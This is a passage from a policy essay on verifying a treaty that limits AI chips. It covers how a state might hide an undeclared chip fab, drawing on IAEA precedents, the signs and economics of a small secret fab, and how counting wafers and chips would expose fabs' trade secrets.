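Even if a verifier controls the exits of every declared fab, a determined state may build an undeclared one. Secret nuclear plants are the closest precedent. The IAEA's original inspections concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. In the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited declared buildings at Iraq's Tuwaitha complex while Iraqi scientists worked on a weapon in others nearby. The extent of the programme became clear after the 1991 Gulf War, and many states then agreed to give the agency wider access.

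Those wider powers have not made the IAEA good at finding secret sites on its own. Baker examined the four states where the agency has investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities, and found no case in which its ordinary procedures had led it to such a site. The investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran began mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq the agency was using special powers from the Security Council. It can request a special inspection under its standard agreements, but in practice it needs credible evidence of a violation first.

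A verifier for chips would probably depend on intelligence agencies in the same way. Only a few states have good satellites and spies, and those states are likely to be the host state's rivals. Their tips can also be wrong. Before the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, UN inspectors visited sites suggested by governments and found no banned weapons. A chip treaty would therefore need to let inspectors visit suspected sites at short notice, without causing a political scandal if they find nothing.

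A secret fab would have some detectable signs. An advanced fab uses a great deal of electricity and water and needs deep, vibration-free foundations. Its most advanced lithography machines weigh about 180 tonnes each and arrive in dozens of containers. A warm roof shows up in infrared satellite images, and Baker notes that snow may not settle on it. Chip factories also release fluorinated gases that scientists can measure in the atmosphere, but so do aluminium smelters and hundreds of ordinary fabs, and a careful operator could filter the exhaust.

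The state could weaken these signs by building a small fab. Making 10,000 chips a year would take fewer than 300 wafers, or less than one a day. An advanced lithography machine exposes about 150 wafers an hour, and each wafer needs about a dozen passes, so one machine could do the year's work in about a day. The fab would still need at least one of every kind of machine, and engineers to run them. Even a small line would probably cost billions of dollars, while its chips would be worth about $300 million a year. At the illustrative leak rate of 0.5% per person per year, a secret shared by 1,000 people would have less than a 1% chance of lasting a year, though the Russian doping case suggests that people can stay silent for longer than that rate implies.

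A state would therefore much rather take extra chips from a declared fab than build a hidden one. Good monitoring at declared fabs is useful even if nobody can rule out hidden ones, because it forces the state to build a hidden fab, which is more expensive and more conspicuous. That benefit would shrink for a state that already had spare chip-making machines in storage or could make its own. The notes on the If Anyone Builds It website suggest stricter rules on sales of chip-making equipment than on sales of chips, because chips are useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for many years after its owner has left the treaty.

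### The cost in trade secrets

A chip verifier who counted wafers, dies and scrap would learn much more than the American inspectors did at Votkinsk. Those inspectors stayed outside the gate, compared lengths and widths with figures in the treaty, and never needed to see how workers assembled a missile. Even so, the Soviet side worried about what the X-ray machine might record on its magnetic tapes.

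The records needed to count chips would also reveal commercially sensitive information, most clearly the fab's yield. Anyone who knows that a fab used 2,800 wafers, with 60 dies on each, to make 100,000 chips can calculate that its yield was about 60%. Customers could use that figure to bargain over prices. Regular counts would also show how quickly the yield was improving. Purchase records would reveal the fab's suppliers and expansion plans, and a gate log would reveal its customers.

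An instrument with a limited display could hide most of this. It would take in the numbers of wafers, crushed dies and tagged chips, and show only whether they balanced. British and Norwegian researchers built their warhead detector on the same principle. The verifier would see the number of chips, which the treaty requires the state to declare anyway, but not the number of wafers. Inspectors who watched the scrap would have to do so without counting it, for instance by sealing it in mixed batches. They would then rely on the instrument, so both sides would need to agree on how it worked and who could examine it.

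Reciprocity might make the remaining exposure easier to accept. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised the treatment of their colleagues in Magna, Utah, and the American commanders flew there to see it for themselves. Each government knew that the other would probably respond in kind to any restriction it imposed. The United States and China both have advanced fabs, so they could make a similar bargain. Taiwan and South Korea would have more to lose, because their companies lead the industry and would reveal more than they learned.

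The staffing would be affordable. If each of 20 fabs needed 30 resident inspectors, as at Votkinsk, the total would be 600 people. At an assumed $250,000 each, they would cost $150 million a year, about half the value of the host state's annual surplus. Searching thousands of employees for objects the size of a postage stamp would take more people. It would also slow production, and the factory would lose revenue whenever its machines stood idle.
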